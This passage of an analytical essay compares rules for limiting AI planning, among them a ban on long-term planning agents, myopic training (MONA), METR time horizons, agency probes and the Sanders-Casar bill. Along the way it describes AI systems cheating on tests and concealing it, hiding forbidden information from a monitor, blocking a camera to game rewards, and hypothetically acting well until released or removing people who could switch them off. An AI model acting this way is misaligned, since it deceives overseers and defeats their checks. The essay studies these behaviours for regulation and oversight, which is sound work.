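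These results suggest that the horizon depends on the task. A model can judge a simple sentence about sport in one forward pass and then write reasoning that leads to that judgment, but it has to count a long sequence step by step. An overseer who tested a model only on counting would underestimate how early it can reach an answer on other tasks.

### Rhymes under the three rules

The broad ban probably forbids what Claude 3.5 Haiku did with the rabbit couplet. The model had two candidate words active, and when the researchers suppressed one, it wrote a line leading to the other. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as using a goal to select what to write, although they did not identify a score the model used to compare the candidates. Gemma-2-2B's "crunchy habit" seems to comply with the ban. Readers could not tell from the two couplets which model had planned, and neither couplet could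 harm them. Haiku could also break the ban in one poem and comply in the next, since the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems.

The world-state rule permits both couplets, because the target is a word in the poem and not an effect on its readers.

Under the horizon rule, a limit measured in words could prohibit Haiku's planning, since the model represented "rabbit" seven words before writing it. But almost everything prohibited by such a strict limit would be harmless, and a slightly stricter one would prohibit choosing "an" because "accountant" comes next. A limit measured in days would permit all the plans in these experiments.

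A model that looks only a few words ahead in each forward pass could still plan months ahead by writing out a plan and reading it back at each step. An overseer who measured the planning horizon from activations alone would approve such a model. The overseer would also have to read the written plan, without assuming that the reasons it gives determined the model's choices.

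## The proposed ban on long-term planning agents

A regulator could also limit planning by looking at how developers build a model, without measuring any plans inside it. Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell proposed such a ban in *Science* in 2024. It would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and would strictly control the resources needed to build them, according to *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Cohen was a fellow.

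### A definition based on design

Cohen explained the proposal in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group. A long-term planning agent is an algorithm "designed to produce plans" and to favour the one it predicts will best serve a given goal over a long period. The main example in current research is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to earn rewards far in the future.

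Part of this definition describes how the algorithm works, since the agent compares plans by their expected results. With only that part, an inspector would have to search the network for candidate plans and their scores. The word "designed" makes the job easier, because a regulator can learn from the training method what a developer was trying to build.

The definition therefore avoids most of the problems that in-context learning causes for the broad ban. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text, so GPT-3 is not a long-term planning agent, whether it completes the French word list by recognising the task or by comparing candidate rules. The regression transformers are not planning agents either. Kimi K3 might qualify because Moonshot designed it partly for long coding projects, but its delta-rule layers do not affect whether it does.

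The Sokoban agent arguably fits the definition, since it was trained with reinforcement learning on puzzles that take dozens of moves. But the ban covers only "dangerously capable" agents, so it would not apply to the Sokoban agent. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) quotes the condition, which applies to any system built with enough resources that it might have dangerous capabilities. Cohen suggested that regulators list the capabilities an agent would need to escape human control, then estimate what resources and training methods could produce them.

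One such resource is compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Cohen would exempt systems below some threshold, which he put at ten to the power of twenty-something, or perhaps thirty-something. Osogami gives a common way to estimate the compute behind a language model:

6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

For Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, this comes to about 3.6 × 10²⁵. A threshold of 10²⁵ would ban a planning agent of that size, while a threshold of 10³⁰ would exempt any agent trained with less than about 27,000 times as much compute. The proposal is easy to apply once someone has chosen a threshold, but choosing one requires forecasting which capabilities a given amount of compute can produce.

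### Why the proposal does not rely on tests

Cohen objects to the alternative of testing each agent and banning only those that fail. To find out whether an agent would escape human control, testers have to give it an opportunity to do so. The agent may take a real opportunity, and if the opportunity is fake, an agent that recognises the test can behave well until its release. Cohen expects fake opportunities to work on weaker agents, perhaps for years and in hundreds of published papers, and then to fail on the first agent that recognises them.

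He expects a capable agent to want to escape, based on an argument about reinforcement learning. An agent that is very good at maximising reward would remove threats to its reward, including people who might switch it off. The full argument rests on several assumptions, including that the agent understands the world at least as well as people do, that it can easily experiment with the source of its reward, and that a successful takeover is possible.

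The argument also assumes that the trained agent pursues reward, which the red-door agent did not. Such an agent might still resist interruption if its goal were far enough away, so the conclusion may still hold, but it would then depend on the agent's actual goal as well as the training method. Cohen accepts that not every long-term planner would be dangerous. However, he thinks nobody yet knows how to build one that could thwart human control but would choose not to, so the ban should stop some harmless systems until researchers can distinguish them from dangerous ones.

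Recent tests partly support his scepticism. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to conceal what it had done. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so obvious, but added that much better behaviour from a future model could be more worrying, because the model might have learned to evade detection. Tests can therefore reveal bad behaviour, but they cannot establish that a sufficiently capable agent is safe.

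### Planning that nobody designed

Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people. He grants that predicting what a person will write may take far more skill than writing it. But a good imitator uses that skill to produce text that advances a goal only about as well as the person's own would. He also acknowledges that someone might retrain an imitator to use its hidden abilities for another objective.

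The exemption depends on whom the model imitates. Laskin and colleagues' transformer, trained only to predict, learned faster than the algorithm it had copied. A transformer trained on the records of long-term planning agents might likewise learn to plan, although its developers designed it to predict. Limiting the exemption to models that imitate humans would exclude this case, but developers would then have to keep text written by AI agents out of the training data.

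The exemption also covers few leading models. In 2024 Cohen called chatbots an "unholy hybrid" of imitation and reinforcement learning. They were technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones, and their strength came from imitating human text. Reinforcement learning has since driven gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Whether a model trained this way on long coding tasks is "designed" for a long time horizon depends on where the regulator sets the limit.

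Osogami objects that the *Science* proposal's only specific criterion is training compute, although much planning happens when people use a model. For example, a program can call a language model thousands of times to explore a tree of possible plans without adding to the model's training compute. Counting the compute used while a model runs would not solve the problem either, because one agent can store its results and another can later build on them without any information about where they came from.

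Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row on its own. If experience shows that sequences of up to 99 actions carry very little risk, regulators could allow 100. An overseer can count actions without knowing whether the agent plans, so this limit also covers planning that nobody designed. But the limit needs a clear definition of an action, since a single command can start a program that runs for a year.

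### Myopia as a property of the model

Evan Hubinger had looked for a limit on how the model reasons. His 2019 essay describes a myopic model as one that considers only how best to answer the current question and ignores long-term consequences. Myopia became his leading candidate for the acceptability predicate because a myopic model has no reason to behave well now in order to misbehave later.

Hubinger suggested that an inspector might recognise myopia as a barrier in the model's planning. The model could predict later events, but its optimization would not take them into account when choosing an answer. He thought such barriers might be common. For example, an agent that optimizes for its beliefs to match the world changes the beliefs rather than the world, so it already optimizes in only one direction.

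In the discussion of the essay, one commenter thought myopia was the wrong property to check for. The commenter reasoned that a model deceives because waiting lets it gain power, so the inspector should check that the model penalises itself for becoming more able to achieve its objective. Another commenter said that a system that optimised only for the next second would use up all the world's resources in half a second if that helped it during the other half. A short horizon prevents this only if the system cannot do much harm within it.

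Hubinger replied that the right property depends on what the model is for. He agreed that myopia would make a model much less capable if it is meant to learn human values and act on them, and that the alternative might be better in that case. But he had in mind a model that learns to imitate a person who can consult the model. A far-sighted version might give the person blank answers, because a person who gets no help is easier to predict. A myopic version would match the person as closely as possible, and so become more useful.

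This is a good answer to the first objection for models that imitate people. It answers the second only because imitation is a fairly harmless objective. Hubinger agreed that myopia alone is not enough for safety, and he warned that a competitive model might only pretend to be myopic. Even a truly myopic model, in searching for the best answer, could choose a procedure that plans ahead. For example, if asked how to invest money, it might return a trading program that pursues profits for years.

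Cohen's Boxed Myopic AI design addresses the half-second problem directly. A reinforcement-learning agent talks to a person in a sealed room and tries to maximise its reward for that one episode. To leave, the person presses a button that ends the episode before the door opens. The agent's actions can therefore affect the outside world only after its reward is fixed. Even if it understood the whole world, the agent would have no reason to influence anything outside the room. Cohen acknowledges that the isolation would make such an agent inconvenient for some commercial uses.

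### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) turned the idea into a training method for language models, *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). The method is meant to stop multi-step reward hacking, where a model takes several steps to earn a high reward in a way its designers would not want.

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action according to its own reward and all the rewards that follow. For the action at step 1, the quantity to maximise is

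r₁ + g × r₂ + g² × r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for step 1 and g, a number up to 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA replaces the later rewards with a₁, an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task:

r₁ + a₁

The overseer makes this judgment without seeing what the action leads to. After the agent acts, it receives r₁ and a₁, and training adjusts that action using only these two numbers. The process repeats at each step. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only those whose individual steps look sensible to the overseer.

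In the first experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a small programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests measured whether they were correct, not whether they were thorough. Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 0.9, but the model's code then scores 1.0 on the easy tests and 0.6 on the thorough ones. The totals are 1.9 and 1.5, so ordinary training favours easy tests. Under MONA, both choices are worth 0.9, so the model has no reason to make its tests easier.

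The results followed this pattern over ten training runs with each method. The ordinarily trained models earned more reward but did worse on high-quality tests they had not seen. They had learned to write tests so simple that their code could pass without solving the problem. The MONA models also tried such strategies during training but did not adopt them.

In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the right decision agreed with the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and with nationality 100% of the time. The ordinarily trained models scored higher than they could have without using nationality, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise.

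These models had hidden the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. For a Welsh applicant, whom the data favoured, one summary listed a small loan and a stable profession. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary emphasised how little money the applicant had left after expenses. Changing the nationalities greatly reduced the accuracy of these models' decisions, which shows that the decisions depended on nationality. The change did not affect the accuracy of the MONA models, which was about as high as possible without knowing the nationality.

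The third experiment used a simple grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step, and the game ends when a camera detects a box going in. An agent that pushes in one box in 10 steps scores 0.9, but one that takes 30 steps to block the camera with one box and then push in both scores 1.7. The fully myopic agent pushed in one box as intended, while agents that planned over longer horizons learned to block the camera.

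### What the training guarantees

Farquhar and colleagues proved that, at any step, an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every state and reward from that point on, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. In this sense, an agent has an incentive to control something if it could score higher by setting it directly. A MONA agent therefore gains nothing from preparing a hack for later, but it can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

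The guarantee depends on where the approval comes from. In one version of the loan experiment, a second model with fixed weights read each summary and made the decision, and the quality of that decision served as the approval. The first model again learned to put nationality into the tone, and the second detected it. A regulator who checked only that the training code passed no reward back to earlier steps would miss this, because the approval itself depended on the later outcome.

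Developers can also limit how many steps back a reward can affect training, which would give the horizon rule an exact figure that can be checked in the training code. Discounting later rewards does not create such a limit, since with a discount factor of g = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still counts for 37% of its value. Even under a strict cut-off, later rewards can influence earlier actions indirectly. If each action is trained on rewards up to two steps ahead, rewards at step 5 shape the action at step 3, and what the agent will do at step 3 affects which action is best at step 1. Farquhar and colleagues think this indirect influence is probably milder than ordinary long-term optimization, though hard to predict.

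None of this shows what the trained network contains. Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA removes an incentive for multi-step hacks but does not guarantee that the model won't carry one out. They cite Richard Ngo's warning that optimization can arise inside the model from its context, which is the problem that led Hubinger to look for an internal property. Text prediction is also scored one token at a time, yet Claude 3.5 Haiku planned a rhyme ahead. MONA does not select for long-term planners, but the model may have learned long-term planning from human text before MONA begins.

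The method can also reduce performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A human overseer would not have approved it in advance, so a model trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore do not recommend the method for current systems, where they think developers can usually still detect and fix reward hacking. A law requiring it today would sacrifice some performance to protect against models that don't yet exist.

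### How long a task models can finish

A limit on planning would also have to fit the models people already use. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures these models by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time human experts need. METR gives people and models the same tasks, mostly in software, and measures how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time.

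The horizon has grown from seconds to days. The earlier figures below come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), presents new evidence on public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the update's main result.

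| Model | Human time for tasks the model can finish | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 4 minutes | |
| o1 (2024) | 40 minutes | |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 3 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 11.3 or over 270 hours | Depends on how METR counts cheating |
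| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | About a working week | |

A limit of one eight-hour day would probably forbid Claude Opus 4.6, but its developer could argue that the true figure may be as low as five hours. A limit of 40 hours would permit or forbid GPT-5.6 Sol depending on how METR treated the cheating, and METR considers neither figure reliable. Measurements this long are uncertain partly because, when METR (2026) enlarged its test suite in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

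Any fixed limit would also soon affect more models. Faisal reports that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, models starting from one working week would reach a four-week limit after about seven months and a 50-week limit after about 20 months.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that models handle much shorter tasks in real work and that their progress there is slower. His evidence includes OpenAI's measurements of its own research, reported in *Research acceleration* (2026). In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. By this measure, the agents succeed half the time only on tasks of a few hours, so they would comply with a one-day limit, which GPT-6 Astra exceeds on METR's tasks.

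A model's time horizon also depends on the kind of work. A January note from METR (2026) gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, so a model with a ten-hour horizon in software might manage only 6 to 15 minutes of such work. In the November update, models also did poorly where success depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A single number for each model would hide these differences, and a regulator worried about takeovers would probably care more about judgment than about well-specified programming tasks.

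A more basic problem is that METR measures how difficult a task is, while the horizon rule concerns how far away the goal is. A programmer needs minutes to write a script that waits a year and then deletes a company's backups, so METR would count writing it as a very short task. Debugging a large program might take a person a week, which METR would count as a long task, but agents typically work several times faster, and the goal may be a program that works the same afternoon. METR's horizon would therefore be better evidence that an agent is "dangerously capable" than that it plans for the long term.

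### Long projects in short steps

METR does not count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because different people could solve them separately. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Written notes can supply that knowledge. An agent that repeatedly records what it has learned and starts afresh from its notes could therefore finish a month's debugging in runs of no more than an hour each.

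A fundraising agent could work the same way. Each morning it reads a file with the goal for the year, the letters already sent and the donations received. It writes one letter, updates the file and stops. If a person wrote the plan and approves each letter, the foresight comes from the person, which is how MONA is meant to work. If the model wrote the plan on the first day and revises it as donations arrive, the system plans a year ahead, and any limit shorter than a year should forbid it. The rule therefore has to cover the file and the program that keeps calling the model.

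The overseer could read the file but might still miss information in it, as the monitor did in the loan experiment. That monitor read the whole rewritten application, which one step had passed to the next, but missed the applicant's nationality because ordinary training had rewarded the model for passing that information on. To trust the fundraising agent's notes, an overseer would therefore also need to know how its developers had trained it, especially whether later donations had ever affected the reward for writing the notes.

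## Laws and proposals that define AI by agency or capability

To check the fundraising agent fully, an overseer would have to examine its training history and look for hidden information in its notes. Legislators rarely ask for such detailed checks. Recent American bills and the EU's AI Act mostly define the systems they cover by what the systems can do, how much computation their training used, or whether they learned from data. A proposal by two Harvard researchers is closer to the rules in the AI safety literature because it would regulate a language model according to its activations.

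### Agency as a reading from the activations

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose to measure how much of an agent a system is, separately from how intelligent it is. They divide agency into three properties:

- Preference rigidity is how consistently the system keeps the same preferences and habits of decision from task to task, whatever the task requires.
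- Independent operation is how far it can proceed without a person, by making reasonable assumptions instead of asking for clarification.
- Goal persistence is how steadily it pursues a goal when obstacles defeat its first approach.

A persistent model of mediocre intelligence could therefore score higher than a highly intelligent one. Boddy and Joseph object that existing tests of agents, including those that measure the length of the tasks an agent can complete, do not separate agency from intelligence.

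For each property, developers would train two probes on scenarios with many steps. One, the reader, gives a score. The other supplies a direction v, and the system adds a multiple of it to the activations h at chosen layers:

h := h + a × v

An operator uses a slider to set a target between −1 and 1, and a controller adjusts *a* until the reader's score reaches that target. An agent that helps run critical infrastructure might get low settings for rigidity and independence but a high one for persistence. Regulators could require tests before release and set limits for each industry and a ceiling for all systems. Insurers could charge more for systems with more agency.

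Boddy and Joseph report no experiments and acknowledge that the approach needs validation. They build on a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues, who used probes to read a chatbot's internal estimate of its user's age, gender, education and social status, and let users change that estimate from a dashboard. Agency is harder to probe for. A user's age helps a model predict the conversation, so training encourages the model to store it. The model may not store its own persistence as a fact anywhere, and a probe could instead detect persistence as a subject of the text. A model writing about a stubborn sea captain might then score high because the captain is stubborn.

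The controller adds another difficulty because pushing activations in a direction related to a probe can change the probe's score without changing behaviour, as in the Sokoban experiments. If a network stores its goal in two places and the reader detects only one, the controller could lower the score from 0.8 to 0.2 without changing what the agent does. Boddy and Joseph would choose the layers where the adjustment has the largest causal effect on separate test tasks. This safeguard is useful, but it covers only behaviour that those tasks bring out.

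They do not discuss in-context learning, but their definitions suggest how the measure should treat it. A model that completes the French word list stops after one answer, so it has no obstacles to overcome. It also switches to Spanish as soon as the examples do, which is the opposite of rigidity. It should score low whether it recognises the task or searches through candidate rules, so a limit on agency would allow many of the harmless models that search, which the broad ban forbids. The model that pulls levers, by contrast, switches to A when B stops paying and continues to collect payouts, which closely fits the definition of goal persistence.

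The prompt can also affect the score. An agent told never to give up would presumably score higher than one with the same weights told to check every step with a person, so a certificate for the weights alone would mean little. A slider could correct for this while the model runs, as long as the user cannot remove it.

### Counting actions instead of measuring agency

Osogami proposes limiting how many actions an agent takes in a row, which requires no probes. The proposal assumes that developers can identify individually harmful actions and exclude them while building the agent. A few actions together add little risk, but nobody can be sure that a sequence of thousands or millions of actions optimised by the agent is safe.

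Osogami avoids measuring the effects of actions. Earlier researchers tried to make agents safe by limiting how much the agents change their surroundings, for example by penalising an agent for making some situations impossible to reach again. This approach is close to the world-state rule, and it works in small grid worlds where a program can observe everything. Nobody can observe the whole state of an open-ended environment, but developers know which actions an agent can take, and the agent can record the ones it does take.

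The weakest part of the argument is the claim that regulators could safely lengthen the permitted sequence as experience accumulates. Osogami describes an agent that behaves harmlessly until a predetermined date, by which time it is already in use. The short sequences it completes before that date provide no evidence about what it will do afterwards, no matter how many there are.

The effect of a limit on actions also depends on what counts as one action. In Osogami's account, an action can be anything from uttering a word to moving a robot arm. If every word counts, a limit of 100 would interrupt the fundraising agent partway through its first letter, but if only finished letters count, the agent could send 100 letters before anyone looked at them.

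Completing the French list takes one word, so few-shot learning would almost never reach the limit. Learning from rewards might reach it, since GPT-4.1 had up to 50 attempts at each Game of 24 problem. But an interruption would not erase what the model had learned, because the rewards would still be in the prompt when a person approved the next batch of actions.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

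According to Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), bills in the United States and the United Kingdom seek to ban superintelligent AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538), in September 2026. It is still in committee (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*).

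*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as a system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or one that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. A system also qualifies if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

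The sponsors' press release, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a narrower ban, in which the first kind of system must exceed human performance across most domains. A model that equalled people at most office work without surpassing them would be superintelligent under the summary's wording but legal under the press release's.

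The wording about easy modification requires evidence about what a model could become, which can differ from what it is now. In one small example, the Sokoban network could solve larger levels after researchers strengthened some of its weights.

The bill also forbids systems that fall short of superintelligence. It defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, as the American magazine Reason reported in November 2026. The bill lists six such traits, which include the capacity to:

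- automate AI research and development or greatly accelerate it;
- hack into computers;
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the last three. Any one of the six traits would make a system illegal. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy it, even for use inside a company. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

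The sponsors argue in their press release that the danger is already here, because AI models can get round restrictions to hack into computers, create new viruses, and automate research to build smarter AI. They add that the companies say they recognise these dangers and want to slow down, yet continue to race ahead. Roll Call reports that Casar told reporters no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. He also said the bill would not pause all AI systems. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he called recursive self-improvement, in which models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input, a critical target.

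In Reason, Del Schlangen uses the sponsors' evidence to argue that if today's models can hack and automate AI research, they already have two of the forbidden traits, so the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current products. Schlangen also cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company used AI in its research. Lawyers could argue about whether that is "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill does not qualify the word "automate" in this way. The bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and does not define it.

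Schlangen's reading of the traits is persuasive, though the sponsors might accept much of it. Casar said in the press release that the bill would "immediately halt" some dangerous capabilities, which implies that models have them or soon will. Banning models with the precursor traits resembles Hubinger's buffer because it stops development before models become catastrophic. Like the buffer, it also forbids some of the most useful models.

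Deception is probably the broadest trait. Nearly every fluent language model could qualify, because the ability to write a convincing villain also lets a model write a convincing lie. A literal reading of this trait is hard to reconcile with the expectation in Tom's Guide that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. Deceptive alignment is much narrower, because it requires a model to behave well in training to protect an objective of its own. A bill limited to deceptive alignment would have to describe the model's reasons for its behaviour, which a bill that lists capabilities does not need to do.

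### Is learning from a prompt self-modification?

Of the listed traits, a system's capacity to modify its own functions is the closest to in-context learning. A language model's weights stay fixed while it reads a prompt, so on a narrow reading it modifies nothing. On a broader reading, the model's function is what it does with an input, and two French examples in the prompt change that. Dherin and colleagues show mathematically that a prompt can have the same effect as a change in the weights, which gives the broader reading some support.

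Test-time-training layers and the delta-rule layers in Kimi K3 nearly meet even the narrow reading. A prosecutor could call their internal updates self-modification, although the effects last only while the model processes the text. Legislators could require a lasting change, but the fundraising agent can alter its behaviour for months by saving notes, without changing its weights.

In-context learning might itself count as a precursor if a court treated the six traits as examples of a wider category. A system that learns new tasks without retraining is a plausible step towards one that matches people at most tasks. However, the phrase "could lead to" has no obvious limit, and it would cover a basic ability such as reading almost as well.

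In-context learning also makes it difficult to remove a capability. Under the bill, a new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. Developers could leave hacking manuals out of the training data, but a user could put one in the prompt. If the model learned to hack from the manual, the agency would have to decide whether the developers had removed the capability.

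### Definitions based on learning and inference

Other legal texts use words that seem to describe in-context learning directly. The John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act, an American defence law of 2018, defines AI partly as a system that "can learn from experience and improve performance" when exposed to data sets. This wording does not distinguish learning during training from learning during use. GPT-3 meets the description through in-context learning if a few examples in a prompt count as a data set. Even if they don't, GPT-3 meets it because its performance improved during training.

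The EU's AI Act of 2024 mentions change during use in its definition of an AI system. Under Article 3(1), such a system operates with some degree of autonomy, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", such as predictions or decisions, for "explicit or implicit objectives". Meeting this definition brings a system within the reach of the Act's other rules but does not in itself make the system illegal.

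A language model that learns in context meets the Act's inference requirement by working out an answer from its prompt, whether or not it uses a search. The 2019 definition of an optimizer requires an explicitly represented objective, but the Act also accepts an implicit one, so an inspector need not find an objective inside the network. The Act's introductory recitals explain adaptiveness as self-learning that lets a system change while in use. Whether in-context learning fits that description depends again on whether a change in activations counts as a change in the system. But under the Act, a system "may" exhibit adaptiveness and doesn't have to, so a model that stopped learning when its weights were frozen is also an AI system.

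In February 2025 the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the AI Act's definition of an AI system. The guidelines exclude some software that improves mathematical optimization, or that speeds up or approximates established methods such as linear regression. They also exclude programs based on classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches through moves.

The broad ban would classify systems in almost the opposite way. Under the guidelines, a hand-written chess program that searches can fall outside the definition of AI, and so can a standard program that fits a line to (1, 2) and (2, 4) by gradient descent. Leela's network falls inside the definition because it learned from data. The transformer that learned to take the same gradient step is harder to classify, because it is a trained neural network but its developer could argue that it only approximates linear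 regression.

The Act uses training compute as a sign of capability, presuming that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider then has further duties, such as supplying technical documentation. S. 2938, an American bill from 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, according to a summary by Congress Docket. Llama 3.1's training took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is between the two thresholds.

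Osogami considers both figures arbitrary. Training compute predicts the abilities of most existing language models because they share the transformer architecture and differ mainly in size and data. It predicts the abilities of an agent less well if the agent plans slowly at first, then retrains itself to carry out similar tasks without planning. An inspector who examined the agent after the retraining might find no search process, as with the chess grandmaster who relies on habits.

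S. 2938 would use criteria besides compute. It defines superintelligence partly by long-term autonomous operation, which resembles the horizon rule but refers to what the system does instead of how far ahead it plans. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the bill would establish a testing programme to assess whether AI could escape human control and to develop options for oversight, including nationalisation.

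### Evidence for a court or an inspector

The wording of a rule determines what mistakes it leads to and what evidence could settle a case. The table compares the broad ban with the main alternatives.

| What the rule refers to | Harmless systems it may cover | Dangerous systems it may miss | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal search (the broad ban) | A regression transformer | A network that has memorised the results of planning | Probes and activation patching |
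| Agency (Boddy and Joseph) | A persistent player of a simple game | A compliant model that helps a user build a weapon | Probe scores and changes in behaviour |
| Consecutive actions (Osogami) | A long routine job | One command that starts a destructive program | Records of actions |
| Capabilities (Sanders and Casar) | A chatbot that can write a convincing lie | A model whose testers never found the right prompt | Tests and demonstrations |
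| Learning and inference (EU AI Act) | A spam filter | A hand-written program | Design and training records |

Capabilities are the easiest property to prove when a model has them. If a model breaks into a test network, it can hack, regardless of how it works internally. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't, because a different prompt might have worked. GPT-4 explored reliably in the five-button game with only one of the combinations of prompt and settings that Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried.

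In-context learning can make it unclear whether a model already had a forbidden skill or learned it during the test. A government expert could add worked examples to the prompt until the model succeeded, and the company could reply that the expert had taught it the skill. A law based on capabilities therefore has to specify how much help testers may give. If it allows no help, a company could sell a model that becomes dangerous when given a page of instructions. If it allows unlimited help, the test may measure the expert's knowledge as much as the model's.

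A limit on agency would depend heavily on how the scale was calibrated. Boddy and Joseph define one unit of adjustment as a shift of one standard deviation in the reader's score on a chosen set of tasks. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 2 for one company's model and 4 for another's. A one-unit adjustment would shift the first score by 2 and the second by 4, but the agents' behaviour would not necessarily change by the same amount. A court would need evidence from the agents' actions to compare them.

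Criminal penalties also make the developer's knowledge important. The Sanders and Casar bill would punish reckless as well as intentional violations, so a company's test results could show that it knew of a forbidden capability and released the model anyway. Under the broad ban, the company could more plausibly claim ignorance, because even specialists had concluded that the Sokoban network probably did not compare plans, and only later found the competing routes inside it.

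## How the cases compare and what a check can establish

The early misjudgement of the Sokoban network could happen with other models, because a verdict under the broad ban is only as reliable as the evidence about what happens inside the model. The table gives the verdict on each main case under each rule, with the evidence for it.

| Case | Broad ban | World-state rule | Horizon rule | Main evidence |
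|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model completing the French word list | Probably permits | Permits | Permits | Disabling attention heads; no search found |
| Trained regression transformer | Forbids, if gradient steps count as search | Permits | Permits | Weights that match a known algorithm; probes in deeper networks |
| Delta-rule layers in Kimi K3 | Forbids, on the same condition | Permits the layers | Permits the layers | Published architecture |
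| Transformer that pulls levers for rewards | Unclear | Forbids, if the payout is real | Permits, unless it plans later pulls | Behaviour when different levers pay best |
| Forecaster of another player's pulls | Unclear | Permits, if nobody acts on the forecast | Permits | How people use the output |
| Leela's chess network | Probably forbids | Permits ordinary games | Depends on whether the limit counts moves or time | Patching the squares of future moves |
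| Transformer trained on Stockfish's estimates | Unclear | Permits ordinary games | Unclear | Playing strength |
| Sokoban network | Forbids | Permits, if the boxes are simulated | Depends on whether the limit counts moves or time | Competing routes in the activations |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku's "rabbit" couplet | Probably forbids | Permits | Permits, unless the limit is a few words | Suppressing the planned word changes the line |
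| Gemma-2-2B's "habit" couplet | Apparently permits | Permits | Permits | No planning features found |
| Fundraising agent that plans a year ahead in its notes (hypothetical) | Unclear | Forbids, if it picks words for their effect on donors | Forbids, if the limit is under a year | Notes, training history and the program that calls the model |

The clearest cases under the broad ban are models that can do little harm, such as a puzzle solver and a network that fits lines. It is unknown whether the ban forbids the fundraising agent, which could do much more harm. The evidence is also stronger when the ban forbids a model than when it permits one. Researchers found the routes in the Sokoban network and changed its behaviour by altering them, while the French word list and the "habit" couplet are permitted because attempts to find a search failed.

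Under the other two rules, the verdict often depends on facts outside the network, such as whether a payout is real, who reads a forecast, or whether a limit counts moves or days. An overseer can establish many of these facts without examining the model's internals. Checking the broad ban requires examining them, and the evidence gets weaker as models grow. Researchers could compare the weights directly for a single attention layer, but for Haiku they had partial diagrams that worked for some prompts.

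### Identical answers from different mechanisms

Suppose a program receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and returns the largest. One version treats the four numbers as candidates, compares them and keeps the largest, which is a small search. Another looks up the answer in a table with an entry for each of the 64⁴ (16,777,216) possible inputs. Both versions give the same answer to every input, so an overseer cannot determine from their outputs which one the broad ban forbids.

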